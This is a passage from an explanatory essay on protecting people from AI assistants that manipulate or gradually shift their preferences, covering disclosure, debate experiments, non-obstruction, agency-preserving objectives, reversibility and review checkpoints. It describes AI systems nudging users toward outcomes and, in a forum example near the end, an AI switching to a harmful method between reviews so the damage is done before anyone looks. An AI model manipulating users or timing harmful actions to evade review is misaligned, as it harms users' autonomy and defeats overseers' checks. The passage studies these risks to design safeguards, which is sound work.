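An approval procedure could also require the AI to disclose what it is trying to persuade the user of, as Christiano and Rohin Shah suggested. This would expose an honest AI that was trying to change someone's mind, but not one that led someone astray without meaning to, like the daughter's assistant. Even when there is something to disclose, disclosure may be too weak, since warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its effect on their attitudes.

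Armstrong proposed several partial safeguards under the name "moderate corrigibility". One is indifference, or designing an AI so that it has no motive to manipulate the person in certain ways. Another is recognising and countering the ways an AI could rig a person's answers. He also wanted AI systems to give accurate, informative answers, and suggested using adversarial agents to reveal anything bad an AI had hidden about an outcome.

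Armstrong admitted that these measures don't solve the problem in theory. At best, he wrote, they turn manipulation into a random walk. In the compass example, this would protect the daughter well for 18 suggestions but hardly at all for 300. The safeguards therefore help most when the series is short, or when people's deeper values pull them back between suggestions. Armstrong recommended them as training wheels for AI advisers that help people work out what humans value.

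A second AI system that argues the other side is similar to his adversarial agents. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested such debates as part of a study with 507 people. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of the same AI model each defended one of the statements, and then chose again.

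Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The result for debate is encouraging but modest. Guessing would score 50%, so about half the gain could have come from people giving up a false belief and guessing instead. Most weaker AI models didn't improve in the same way when they judged the debates, so developers can't assume that a weaker one could replace the overseer.

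Researchers can score these judgements because the questions have known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. The question of whether the daughter should want a banquet has no known answer. An opponent could still remind her that her father asked for a quiet meal, but neither study tested whether debate protects people's values.

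Two copies of one model may also share a bias, like the king's ministers in Armstrong's example, and then neither would point it out. Reading both sides also takes time. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study were about 600 words long, or two to three minutes of reading for each decision.

### Keeping other options open

The procedures so far ask the person to judge each suggestion better. Another approach is to check how much choice the suggestions leave her. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a standard for this called non-obstruction. Let $V_P(\text{on})$ be how well a person could achieve a goal $P$ if she turned the AI on, and $V_P(\text{off})$ how well she could achieve it without the AI. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals $S$ if

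$$V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in } S$$

In Turner's example, a person without the AI can have either doughnuts or dogs. If she turns the AI on, it gives her pancakes no matter what she wants. This is fine if she likes pancakes best, but it obstructs her if she would rather have a dog. Turner applies the same reasoning to manipulation. If someone who asks an AI for help buying shoes would end up with blue ones no matter what she had wanted at first, the AI has probably manipulated her.

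The standard covers drift as well as steering, because it depends on what happens, not on what the AI intended. It also doesn't require deciding which Alice is right. If $S$ includes both eating well and being content, the soothing assistant fails the standard, because it makes Alice worse at eating well than she would have been without it.

However, the result depends on what would happen without the AI. Turner notes that if everyone were doomed anyway, an AI that killed them would count as non-obstructive. A less extreme version affects firms that hand decisions to AI. Once its competitors have done so, a firm may do worse at nearly everything if it switches its own AI off. Each firm's AI then passes the test for that firm, while people as a whole lose influence. Turner meant non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI systems, since nobody can calculate what a person would do in pursuit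 of every possible goal. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later analysed the idea formally, defined a related property called shutdown instructability, and proved that this property preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, want an AI to protect people's options directly. They define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in future and being able to achieve them. The AI would then choose the action $a$ that maximises

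$$\text{predicted approval of } a + K(F_t, a)$$

Here $F_t$ is the total value of the goals open to the person now, and $K$ is what that total would become after $a$, with a penalty for any goal that loses value. The penalty makes it harder for a large gain in one goal to outweigh a loss in another. Suppose a change to the dinner raises food from 5 to 9 and lowers quiet from 5 to 2, leaving price at 5. The plain total rises from 15 to 16. If a score that has fallen counts for only a fifth of its value, the total drops to 14.4, and the AI would make the change only if the daughter's approval made up the difference.

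Mitelut and colleagues tested an AI's effect on people's options only in simulations. A simulated person chose repeatedly among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run, while random events changed how much they valued each one. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it estimated the person valued most and made that option seem slightly more valuable. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but the nudges reinforced one another, and the person ended up choosing a single option.

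Basing the AI's recommendations on the person's original values reduced this effect but didn't prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the AI could change the value of any option preserved the choices, though Mitelut and colleagues call this a trivial result. Real people would be much harder to protect, because the AI would have to forecast how each of its actions would affect their future choices and everyone else's. The researchers accept that this would take enormous computation, and suggest checking actions against basic human rights as a practical substitute.

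Keeping actions reversible is far simpler. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins to permanent changes. A recycle bin would have saved Grigorev's database without requiring him to understand the command any better. Reversibility helps less when the person's wishes change. The daughter can withdraw the invitations, but she won't want to if she now looks forward to the party.

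### Stopping for review

An AI could also stop after a set amount of work and wait for the person to check it. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong. Someone who checks only at the end will find at least one error about 45% of the time, and may have to redo all 30 steps. If she checks after every ten steps, she never has to redo more than ten at once.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing when an AI agent should pause so that its user can check its work. The researchers first watched eight people supervise AI agents. Most disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". The researchers then calculated which stopping points would minimise the total time spent on checking and repairs. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these stops to a single check at the end,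 and tasks took 13.5% less time on average.

Regular reviews can save time and prevent damage, at least when the person knows what the result should look like. The study's participants were repairing mistakes, and it didn't test whether reviews protect people whose preferences are changing.

A limit on the amount of progress between reviews can also fail. In one forum discussion, a user suggested that an AI should halt whenever it was 99.95% sure that it had improved its results by at least 1%. Another user replied that a harmless method might work best up to a point and a harmful one beyond it. The AI could switch to the harmful method between reviews and do the damage before anyone looked. The reviewer would therefore need to see what the AI intended to do next as well as what it had done.

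When the person may have changed, it matters who does the review. The daughter could ask a brother who hadn't seen any of the suggestions to compare the dinner with her original request. She could also wait before reviewing it herself. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation had disappeared five to ten months later. A dinner can rarely be postponed that long, and the experiments don't show whether waiting a week would be enough.
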